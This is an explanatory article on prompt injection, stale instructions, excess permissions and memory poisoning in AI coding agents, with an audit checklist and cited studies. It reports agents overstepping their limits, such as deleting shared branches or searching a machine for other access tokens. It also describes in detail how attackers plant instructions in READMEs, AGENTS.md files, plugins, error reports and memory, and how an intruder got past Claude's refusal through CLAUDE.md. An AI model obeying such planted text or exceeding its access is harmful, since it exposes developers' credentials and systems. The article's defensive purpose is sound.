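# Prompt injection and excess permissions in AI coding agents

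## How a coding agent turns text into actions

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, is a large language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a developer's request. It runs on the developer's own computer or on a build server, often with all of the developer's access. During a task, it reads a lot of text that the developer did not write, such as documentation, bug reports, error messages and web pages, and some of that text may contain instructions. If an attacker put the instructions there and the model follows them, this is called a prompt injection. Even without an attacker, instructions that are out of date or badly worded can lead the agent to delete the wrong files. In both cases, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

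### The loop

A language model on its own only outputs text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions. Anthropic counts file access, shell execution (running commands as a person would at a terminal), permission checks, memory loading and the loop itself among the harness's functions. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives for its next output. The context holds the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker), descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request, any context files and memory, and everything that has happened so far in the session.
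2. The model processes the context and outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to read a certain file, say, or to run a certain command.
3. The harness checks the tool call against its permission settings and then runs it, refuses it or asks the developer.
4. The harness appends the result to the context as more text and sends the longer context back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no tool call.

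A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds standing instructions for one project, and the harness loads it automatically. Memory consists of notes that the agent or the harness saves in one session and loads in later ones. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. The server's tool descriptions also become part of the context.

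In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass, the model requests a test run and gets back three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and on the fourth, it outputs a sentence reporting that they pass. The developer's request was six words long, and nearly everything else that shaped the edit came from files and command output.

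*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context that OpenAI's Codex agent builds for its model. Each item in the opening context has a role, in this order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Codex first inserts a message with the role "developer" that describes the sandbox (an environment in which the operating system, not the model, blocks access outside set limits) and the rules for asking permission. It then adds standing instructions gathered from several sources, a note of the current folder, and finally the developer's request. These last three all have the role "user", so the standing instructions have the same nominal rank as the request. When the model calls for the project's README, the introductory document in most code projects, Codex runs a command that prints the file and appends the whole text to the context.

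The permission check in step 3 is usually lighter for reading than for other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which file reads and searches run without review because they cannot change anything. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, while shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through a further check. If the harness refuses a call, it returns the refusal to the model as a tool result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The agent therefore keeps running after a refusal, with whatever prompted the blocked action still in its context.

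### Injected instructions, confused instructions and excess permission

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker controls the prompt itself, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a file, issue, web page, email or tool output that the agent reads later. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the term more narrowly, requiring the instructions to come from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. The difference matters little for a coding agent on a laptop, because the user is normally the developer whose code and credentials are at risk, so the attacks to plan for are the indirect ones.

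The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form and gave the first systematic description of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches outside material for the model, anyone who can write to that material can try to steer the model, and they compared processing such material to executing someone else's code. In one test, they placed instructions in a comment inside a software package and looked at what GitHub Copilot would then suggest to a developer who had the package open. The attack was possible but very sensitive to the surrounding text, and it was much less effective inside larger applications. The test is now old and was a weak measurement. Copilot at the time suggested lines of code that a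 developer had to accept before anything happened, whereas a coding agent can run commands itself.

A confused instruction is a stale, ambiguous or conflicting instruction that leads the agent to go beyond what the developer meant, with no attacker involved. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal log of such incidents, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have been a colleague's.

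The harness can also change which instructions reach the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that when a session outgrows the model's context window, the harness replaces the history with a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a developer typed "leave the database alone" two hours ago, the model may no longer receive that instruction. Claude Code also adds some instructions of its own, such as how to credit the agent when it saves changes, so the agent may follow a rule that nobody on the team wrote.

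Over-permissioning, or giving an agent more access than its task needs, is common because it is convenient. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, notes in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers run agents with automatic acceptance on, so the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and very little oversight. OWASP says a compromised agent in that state has the same reach as a compromised workstation. Permissions also accumulate one at a time through allow rules, which are saved settings that let every matching action run without the developer's approval. A rule that allows any Python script grants far more access than a rule for one test command, because a script can do whatever the account running it can do.

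### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Before the model processes a context, software converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The system prompt, the request and the contents of the README end up in one sequence, and the model uses that sequence to predict the next token. Special markers label each stretch of text with its role, but these markers are also tokens, and the model gives them weight only because it was trained to.

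People with a background in web security often recognise this as a version of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form, the website pastes it into a command, and the database runs it. The UT Austin slides put both attacks in one old class of bug, in which software acts on untrusted input. The attacks do share that cause, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that they differ in how they can be fixed. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. A language model has no equivalent of these slots, because all it does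 is predict the next token. Methods such as marking the data or training the model to prefer real instructions try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none internally.

David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should make attacks less likely and limit their impact, and should not use a model for the job if the remaining risk is too high.

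Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found some direct evidence for this view inside the models, which they present in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activations which role the model was assigning to each token. The training data were identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers, so the markers were the only thing the probes could learn from. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' text inside the markers for tool output. The probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool, so the phrasing affected the role the model assigned more than the markers did.

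The study covers four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may differ. It also assumes that models represent roles as directions in their activations, which a linear probe can detect. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the probe readings tracked behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal) rose from 2 per cent where the probes rated the planted command least user-like to 70 per cent where they rated it most user-like.

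OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company sees on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. Ye and colleagues also found that most of their models resisted ordinary injections, but they attribute this to familiarity with known attack patterns rather than an understanding of where the text came from. If they are right, models should be less resistant to adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. OpenAI is more hopeful about training. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person does, but adds that relying on this is not always feasible or affordable. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* also quotes the company calling deterministic guarantees "challenging". It is still unclear how rare successful injections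 can become, so anyone setting up an agent today has to assume that some will succeed.

### From a sentence in a README to an unwanted command

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar code library and asks the agent to get its tests running. The model first calls a tool to read the README, and the harness allows the call because reading changes nothing. Among the setup steps, someone has planted an instruction for AI tools to send the contents of a local credentials file to an outside address. The harness appends the README to the context, which puts the planted instruction in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's request.

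The model may treat the sentence as part of a document and not act on it, or it may output a tool call that reads the file and sends it. The harness and the operating system then determine whether the call succeeds. If the agent's account cannot read the credentials or cannot reach unknown addresses, the command fails and the model receives an error message as text. If an allow rule covers all shell commands, the account can read the file, and the network is open, the command leaks the credentials, which restoring the project to yesterday's version cannot undo.

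So an instruction causes harm only if the model obeys it and the agent has the authority to carry it out. OpenAI makes the same point using two terms from conventional security analysis. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

An agent can do this kind of damage without an attacker. Suppose a three-year-old README, written in good faith, includes a step to wipe the database before running the tests. When the author wrote that step, the project's settings pointed to a scratch database on each developer's machine, but they now point to one that the whole team shares. The agent turns the instruction into an action in the same way and wipes the shared database. The same limit on its access would have prevented this. A filter that looks for malicious text probably would not, because the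 README contains none.

David C passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied literally to the README, this rule would prevent the agent from running the tests, because a stranger should not be able to run anything on the developer's machine. But running the tests does not require the developer's credentials, and once the library's dependencies are installed, it seldom requires open access to the internet. The UT Austin slides reach a similar compromise for reviewing a stranger's code. The agent has to read the untrusted text to do the review, so the developer removes either its access to secrets or its ability to send data out.

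### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, meaning it has the right goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. It may be responding to a prompt injection. Finally, its model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

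Prompt injection clearly belongs to this subject, and overeager behaviour and honest mistakes partly do. Many of them start from a confused instruction. The deleted branches came from a vague request, and the shared database incident in the example above came from an outdated one. Others have no faulty instruction behind them. Anthropic's log includes an agent that met a login error halfway through a task and began searching the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens. Rewording the request would not reliably have prevented this, but the search would have found nothing if the tokens had been out of reach, so this is a case of excess permissions.

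Model misalignment is a separate problem. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it was not seeing the problem in practice at the time, though it tests every model it releases for misalignment. Tight permissions would also restrain a misaligned model, since blocking a harmful command works the same way whatever produced it. Cleaning up a README or rewriting a request would not remove a model's misaligned goals, and detecting them takes other methods.

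## List every source that can give the agent instructions

An audit of a coding agent begins with a list of every source that can put text into the agent's context. For each source, the auditor records who can write to it, when the text reaches the model, and whether the harness presents it as an instruction or as data. The table covers the usual sources for an agent on a developer's machine. Most teams will need to add a few more, such as a chat channel the agent reaches through an MCP server.

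| Source | Who can write to it | When it loads | How the harness treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's prompt | The developer, and any program that can start the agent | With each request | Instruction |
| Context files | Anyone whose changes reach the folder, including dependencies and sometimes websites | At the start of a session; files in subfolders sometimes later | Instruction |
| Memory | The agent, drawing on whatever it read earlier | At the start of a session | Instruction |
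| Settings files and hooks (commands tied to an event) | Anyone who can change the project, and malware on the machine | When the project opens or the event occurs | Neither: the harness applies them itself |
| Skills and plugins | The publisher, and whoever controls the publisher's repository | Short descriptions at the start, the rest on use | Instruction, often with code attached |
| MCP tool descriptions | The maker of the server | When the server connects | Instruction on how to use the tool |
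| Tool results | Whoever wrote the file, command output or project history that the tool returned | During the task | Data |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, anyone with an account | When the agent fetches them, or automatically in a pipeline | Data |
| Error reports | Anyone who can cause or submit an error | When the agent queries the error tracker | Data |
| Dependency documentation | The maintainers, and whoever now owns the names and addresses in it | During the task | Data |
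| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its commenters and advertisers | When the agent searches or browses | Data |

"Data" in the last column is only the label that the harness attaches. The model can still follow instructions in text with that label, so an auditor should treat every row as a possible source of instructions and rank the rows by who can write to them.

Even a prompt that appears to come from the developer may come from an attacker. Pillar Security, an AI security company, traced a campaign in which an attacker published a malicious extension for VS Code, a code editor. The extension started the major coding agents with the fewest possible restrictions and gave them a prompt to collect credentials. The harness had no obvious way to distinguish that prompt from one the developer had typed.

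Settings files are easy to leave off the list because they contain no advice for the model. Google Cloud distinguishes project files that instruct an agent from those that trigger commands when someone opens a project or runs its normal setup. The second kind doesn't need to influence the model. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point found a flaw in Claude Code that let a project's settings file run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. Claude Code no longer has that flaw, but malware can also edit the settings directly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a family of malware that adds its own hooks to Claude Code's settings. The hooks can keep running after the developer removes the infected package because they are stored outside it.

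### How the harness finds context files

Context files need the closest look, because the harness loads them automatically and presents them as instructions. AGENTS.md is the closest to a common format. According to *AGENTS.md*, a reference page on the format, more than 60,000 open-source projects use it, and Codex, Cursor, Windsurf, Devin and GitHub Copilot's coding agent all read it without extra setup. Aider reads it only if the developer adds it to a configuration file. Claude Code has CLAUDE.md, and Cursor and Copilot also have their own rule files. A repository whose contributors use different agents can easily contain three sets of standing instructions, and editing one does not update the others.

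The tools also search for instruction files differently. According to Bolin, Codex adds the user's personal file first, then any files from the top of the project down to the current folder. Windsurf always loads the file at the top of the project and applies a file in a subfolder only to work in that subfolder. Copilot's coding agent gives precedence to the file nearest the folder it is working in. The same request can therefore come with different instructions depending on where the developer starts the agent, so an auditor has to repeat the check from each folder where people start it.

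Once loaded, a context file tends to stay in the agent's context. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) reports that Codex keeps the contents of AGENTS.md even when it summarises the conversation to save space. After a few hours, a bad rule in the file can still be in effect when the developer's typed correction is no longer in the summary.

Prompt Security, another security company, notes that the AGENTS.md specification contains no security model and no guidance for tools that load a file from an untrusted source.

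### Which instruction wins

When instructions conflict, which one takes precedence depends on whether software or the model resolves the conflict. Software applies permission settings in a fixed order. In Claude Code, for example, settings that an organisation's administrators deploy override project and user settings. For the most sensitive files, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a company-wide block that developers cannot lift, even by manually approving the action.

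No such mechanism resolves conflicts between pieces of text. The main conventions are that the nearest context file overrides more distant ones and that an explicit request from the user overrides any file. The harness cannot enforce these conventions because it only assembles the text, so the model has to detect the conflict and resolve it as it was trained to. In Codex, roles don't settle the conflict either, because the file and the request rank equally. An organisation that wants to guarantee that agents never push code straight to the main branch needs a rule on the server, because an instruction in a context file only makes compliance likely.

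Some evidence suggests that a context file can have more influence than the conventions imply. ETN reports Check Point's account of an intruder who broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Claude refused at first, but the intruder then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences) into CLAUDE.md, and every later session adopted them. This was not a controlled comparison, and the intruder may have changed other things too. In a more direct test, Backslash Security found in July 2026 that Codex, in its non-interactive mode, acted on an AGENTS.md file before the user's request. That test no longer works, but Backslash argues that the agent's safety checks still vary with its mode. An inventory should therefore record the mode as well as the files.

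This result is probably compatible with a finding from ETH Zurich, though the two appear to conflict. IT Brew's *How to guide a coding agent* quotes the researchers' conclusion that context files have "only marginal effect on agent behavior". Much of what people write in these files repeats what the agent could learn from the code anyway, such as which test program the project uses, so it changes little. An instruction that departs from what the code suggests can change the agent's behavior more. If this explanation is right, a team can delete most of the redundant lines with little effect on the agent, and the few lines that remain are much easier to audit.

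### A contradictory rule with no attacker

Suppose a company keeps all its code in one repository. Two years ago, the billing team wrote a context file for its folder, with a rule to keep all changes to the database's structure in one script and to edit that script in place. This worked well before the product had customers, because everyone rebuilt their database from scratch each morning. Now that the product has launched, the context file at the top of the repository has a rule that every change needs a new script and that nobody may edit an old one, but nobody remembered to delete the billing team's rule.

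A developer asks the agent to add a tax number to invoices. The agent is working in the billing folder, so under the nearest-file convention it follows the old rule and edits the existing script. The tests pass because they build a fresh database from the edited script. The live database ran that script long ago and will not run it again, so the new field never appears there, and invoicing breaks after the next release.

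Limiting the agent's access would not have prevented this mistake, because the task requires editing that folder. A scan for malicious text would not have caught it either. If a harness loads both files together, the model receives two opposite rules and may follow either, so the mistake may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it.

Each context file needs an owner who deletes outdated rules as well as adding new ones, and anyone who changes the top-level file should search the lower ones for contradictions. It also helps to write the reason next to each rule. If "Never edit an old script" comes with a note that the live database has already run those scripts, a reader can judge whether the rule still applies. Where a simple check can enforce a rule, such as a test that fails if an old script changes, the team no longer depends on the model to follow it.

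### Who else can write a context file

In a shared repository, anyone can edit the context file if the team accepts the change. In the campaign that Pillar Security traced, the attacker replaced this file in one project that used Claude Code to review proposed changes. Claude Code detected the planted instructions and refused them within 82 seconds. Pillar Security had warned in March 2025 that shared rule files for Cursor and Copilot could hide instructions in characters invisible to human reviewers. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* reports that in December 2025, Prompt Security demonstrated that VS Code added the contents of AGENTS.md to every Copilot chat request without separating documentation from commands.

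A dependency (outside code that a project uses) can also write the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library, built by the company's security testers, that created its own AGENTS.md inside Codex's working environment. Codex then added a delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is partly fair, because the library was already running code of the attacker's choosing. But the planted file extended the attacker's influence from the build environment to the code the team would ship, even with the agent's internet access switched off.

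### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

A case from October 2026 showed that an agent's instructions can also come from websites. The security company Forever Security monitors coding agents on its customers' computers. Its software stopped one agent from installing a package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, because the package was already known to be malicious. The researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working, but nobody knew how the file had got there.

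Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October, argues that a website could have put the customer's file in the downloads folder. Browsers commonly save files there without asking about each one, so visiting a page can be enough to add one. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this with a harmless file. The demonstration shows that a website can add a file this way, but not that the customer's file arrived this way. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* adds that the method depends on the browser and its settings.

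The researchers then tested the file on Codex, its apparent target. Codex carried out the instructions in more than 90 per cent of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in for the package, and the researchers ran the real one only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The attack did not depend on the task the user requested, but Codex had to trust the folder already, which it does once the user has worked there. Codex also changed its own settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects ran the attacker's command too.

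Claude Code was harder to compromise, so the researchers had to write a different file with a different aim. About 50 per cent of the time, this file led the agent to redirect its traffic through a server they controlled, which exposed the user's login token. The two rates should not be used to rank the products, because the attacks differed in content and goal. The files had also been refined until they worked, so the rates probably reflect the worst case more than an average planted file.

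It is hard to know how many people are exposed. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. These are customers of one security company with a product to sell. Still, the habit is understandable, since people keep the files they want help with in Downloads.

Weizman and Samet say OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. The agent loaded the instructions in its folder, as its makers intended. They compare it to a browser, which is also working correctly when it displays a phishing page. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a program from the internet, but a plain text file does not trigger that check.

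The argument is right about the loading of the file but goes a little too far. A maker could make the harness ignore context files in Downloads, or ask the user about any file the operating system has marked as coming from the internet. The harness could also stop the agent from editing its own settings, which NVIDIA already considers mandatory. That would have blocked the lasting part of the Codex attack, though the model would still have received the planted text. Until then, the researchers advise against starting an agent in Downloads and recommend reading any context file written by someone else before an agent loads it. Anyone who finds a planted file should also replace their login token.

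### Plugins that change after review

A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* explains that a skill can also contain scripts for the agent to run. A plugin can bundle skills with hooks, commands and MCP servers, and the user agrees only once, when installing it. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a Claude Code plugin inherits the user's full permissions, and that one component can call another that the user never reviewed.

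Estimates of how many skills are dangerous vary with the definition. Trent cites a study in which the security company Snyk found at least one critical problem, such as a carelessly exposed password, in about 13.4 per cent of the skills it examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or fewer than one in 600. Most bad skills are therefore probably carelessly written rather than malicious, but they can still do damage if they have full permissions.

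Reviewing a plugin before installation helps only if the reviewed version is the one that runs. Marketplaces try to guarantee this by pinning, which ties a plugin to one exact version of its code. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described how pinning had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin still appeared intact. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so that code could replace a plugin a developer had installed months earlier.

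AIR sells a plugin marketplace and has an interest in alarming its customers, but the agent makers' responses suggest that the flaw was real. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google had withdrawn support for Gemini CLI and did not plan a fix, and Microsoft had not shipped one for Copilot. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, pointed out that its platform blocks the technique, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere.

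For each plugin, the inventory should record its version, the repository that hosts it, who controls that repository and whether the plugin updates itself. It should also record the agent's version, because the check that failed was in the agent.

### Tickets and error reports

Developers often ask an agent to fix whatever is in the queue, and strangers may be able to add to it. In June 2026, Tenet Security showed that an attacker could submit false error reports to Sentry, a popular service that collects errors from running software. Sentry accepts reports from programs on users' machines, so the key for submitting them is public. The agent fetched a false report through an MCP server and followed the repair advice in it with the developer's full privileges.

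*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a success rate of 85 per cent across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents followed the false advice even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys would let an attacker submit false reports, though some of them may never connect an agent to Sentry.

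Work-tracking systems have the same weakness. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing work, could lead an agent to sensitive data through the developer's own permissions. Public GitHub issues have also influenced agents in automated pipelines (PointGuard AI, *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)*).

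For the inventory, the risk from each of these systems depends on who can submit text to it. Teams tend to trust them because they are internal tools with a login page, but an error tracker that any visitor can write to belongs in the same risk group as a public web page, even if only staff can read it.

### Documentation and web pages

Some live web pages already contain instructions planted for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found. Several were fairly harmless, such as a demand that the AI credit a particular author, but one tried to make coding agents delete files. Their presence does not show that any agent obeyed them.

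Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted malicious steps into 500 README files from open-source projects and had agents set the projects up. The agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85 per cent of cases. When the researchers put the instruction two links away from the README, the rate was about 91 per cent, so an inventory that stops at the README misses much of what the agent will read. Fifteen people also each checked three files for anything unusual, and none identified the planted step. The group was small, but the result is a reason not to rely on a quick look through the documentation.

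An attacker may not need to plant any text. Many companies now publish llms.txt, a guide to their website or product written for AI agents. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the research group Pandex checked more than 8,000 of these files and found 120 websites whose guides pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Some of the names were typos, and others had belonged to products that the company later renamed or dropped. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them, and the first report came within an hour.

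In the group's tests, agents fetched and ran the package when asked only to build a project from the vendor's documentation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports success rates of 90 per cent or more for two OpenAI models and 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort. The researchers also found one case in which someone had already done this with real malware.

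The vendor itself wrote the text in these guides, and at first it was just out of date. It became dangerous when a stranger could claim the name it pointed to. Checking who can edit the documentation would not reveal this problem, so the auditor also has to check that each package and address the agent will fetch still belongs to the vendor.

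## Limit what the agent remembers between sessions

A misleading README or web page normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. But if the agent saves a note about what it read, the harness can load that note into later sessions, even after someone has corrected the page. When an attacker causes this, security researchers call it memory poisoning. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites OWASP's definition of the term as persistent corruption of an agent's memory that influences its later decisions.

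### What the agent saves and where

Claude Code keeps two kinds of text between sessions. Developers write the first, a context file called CLAUDE.md, and usually commit it with the code, so colleagues can review each change. The agent writes the second, which Anthropic calls auto memory, and decides what to save. These notes cover the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, ongoing work and decisions, and where to find outside information. Auto memory is on by default on a developer's own machine.

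The notes are plain text files in the user's home directory, with one folder per repository. An index file, MEMORY.md, has a line for each note, and separate topic files hold the detail. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens the topic files only when it needs them. The folder is normally outside the repository, so a new note doesn't appear in a pull request.

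The harness does not enforce either kind of text, and both are just part of the context. Memory used to rank higher because Claude Code put user memories in the system prompt. Cisco then found a way to compromise that memory, and the compromise lasted across projects, sessions and reboots. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attack used a malicious npm package to change the user's memory files and a hook. In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a member of the Cisco team, calls this the right fix for that attack but asks how many other tools still trust memory implicitly. The fix also leaves the memories in the context, where the model can still follow them.

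Some agents keep memory in a database instead of files. The memory system Mem0, for example, stores each note with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the current task. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) points out that this kind of retrieval ranks notes by similarity and never checks whether they are trustworthy. An auditor needs a way to export the database, since there may be no file to read.

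### How one reading becomes a standing rule

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, give an example from office work that shows each step:

1. On 30 May, a user asks the agent to review a supplier's PDF. An attacker has added a payment instruction to it, valid only until 30 June.
2. The agent summarises the instruction as a preference of the supplier and leaves out the end date.
3. The agent saves the summary to memory.
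4. On 13 July, the agent retrieves the note while processing an invoice and sends the payment to an obsolete account.

When the agent first reads the instruction, the harness labels it as the contents of a document. The saved note is in the agent's own words and may no longer mention the document. Later sessions load it alongside the user's real preferences. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes the result as a stored record that the agent treats as if it came from an authenticated source. In its example, a help-desk agent reads a forged log entry claiming that a user named Bob is an administrator. The agent gives Bob administrator rights and records them in memory. A later session trusts his requests because of that record, and would do so even if the log entry had been deleted.

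An honest instruction can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a test server is down for the afternoon, and a developer tells the agent to skip the tests that depend on it. The agent saves this as a correction, without the reason or the date. The server is back the next morning, but the agent keeps skipping those tests for weeks, and a bug reaches customers. An end date on the note would have prevented this, but checking the note's source would not have, because the instruction did come from the developer.

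### Tests on MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md

Research on memory poisoning predates the current coding agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites two earlier attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. MINJA corrupted an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. Newer tests use complete agents and the files those agents load.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results for individual files in *AutoRedClaw*, published in October. They used a model to generate tasks, attacks, and the files and websites needed to run them. The tasks ranged from submitting expenses to setting up a development environment. For each type of file, 30 cases tested whether outside text could get the agent to save a malicious instruction there. Another 30 started with the instruction already in the file and tested whether the agent carried it out during a later task. All agents ran with default settings.

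The table gives attack success rates as percentages for five of the combinations. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant that keeps its memory in files, and SeClaw is a similar one designed for security. The context file is CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for the others.

| Harness and model | Context file: saved | Context file: carried out | MEMORY.md: saved | MEMORY.md: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
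| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 63.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3 | 13.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| SeClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

In OpenClaw, these two models saved malicious instructions to MEMORY.md about as often as to AGENTS.md, but they carried them out less often from MEMORY.md. The difference was five cases out of 30 for each model, which is only weak evidence that the context file has more authority. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out instructions in OpenClaw's MEMORY.md even more often, in 80 and 93 per cent of cases. The study did not test Claude Code's auto memory, and OpenClaw's results may not apply to it.

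The harness made a large difference. With the same Claude model, instructions planted in the context file succeeded in 87 per cent of cases in OpenClaw and 13 per cent in Claude Code. Some of that gap may not be due to better security, because an agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to do harm. Claude Code completed only 37 per cent of the legitimate tasks in those cases, compared with 83 per cent for OpenClaw.

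These rates are also higher than an attacker could expect from a first attempt, because Li and colleagues kept only cases in which the attack had already worked in a trial run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 20 per cent of the cases generated for planting an instruction qualified. This selection probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Gadgil and colleagues, who found it hard to get Claude Code or Codex to rewrite their own files using outside text, but tried this only in preliminary experiments. An attacker can do what Li and colleagues did, generating attacks in bulk and keeping the ones that work, at a cost they put below $0.10 per successful case.

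### A model can refuse an instruction and leave it in the file

Gadgil and colleagues studied what happens after a malicious instruction is already in a file. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and ran each test ten times. In one test, a rule in the context file told the agent to add code that exposed the user's private key. Claude Opus 4.7 never added the code, but in a three-session version of the test, the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten runs. In a similar test with a planted advertising rule, Opus identified the rule as a probable injection and offered to delete it, but left the decision to the user.

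That caution is reasonable, since an agent that freely deletes its user's instructions would cause other problems. But the next session may use a weaker model. Claude Haiku 4.5 added the key-exposing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The researchers attribute the increase to the first session leaving the code in a project file, which made it look like normal practice in the later session.

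The Codex models edited the files more often. GPT-5.2 removed the private-key rule in every run, and GPT-5.5 did so in eight of ten. GPT-5.2 did less well with an instruction to install an outdated package with known security flaws. It did not install the package, but in at least one run it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md from a file that the agent opens only when needed. So a test of memory should check the files afterwards as well as the agent's actions, and a developer who sees a warning about a planted rule should delete the rule before starting another session.

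### Decide which notes to keep

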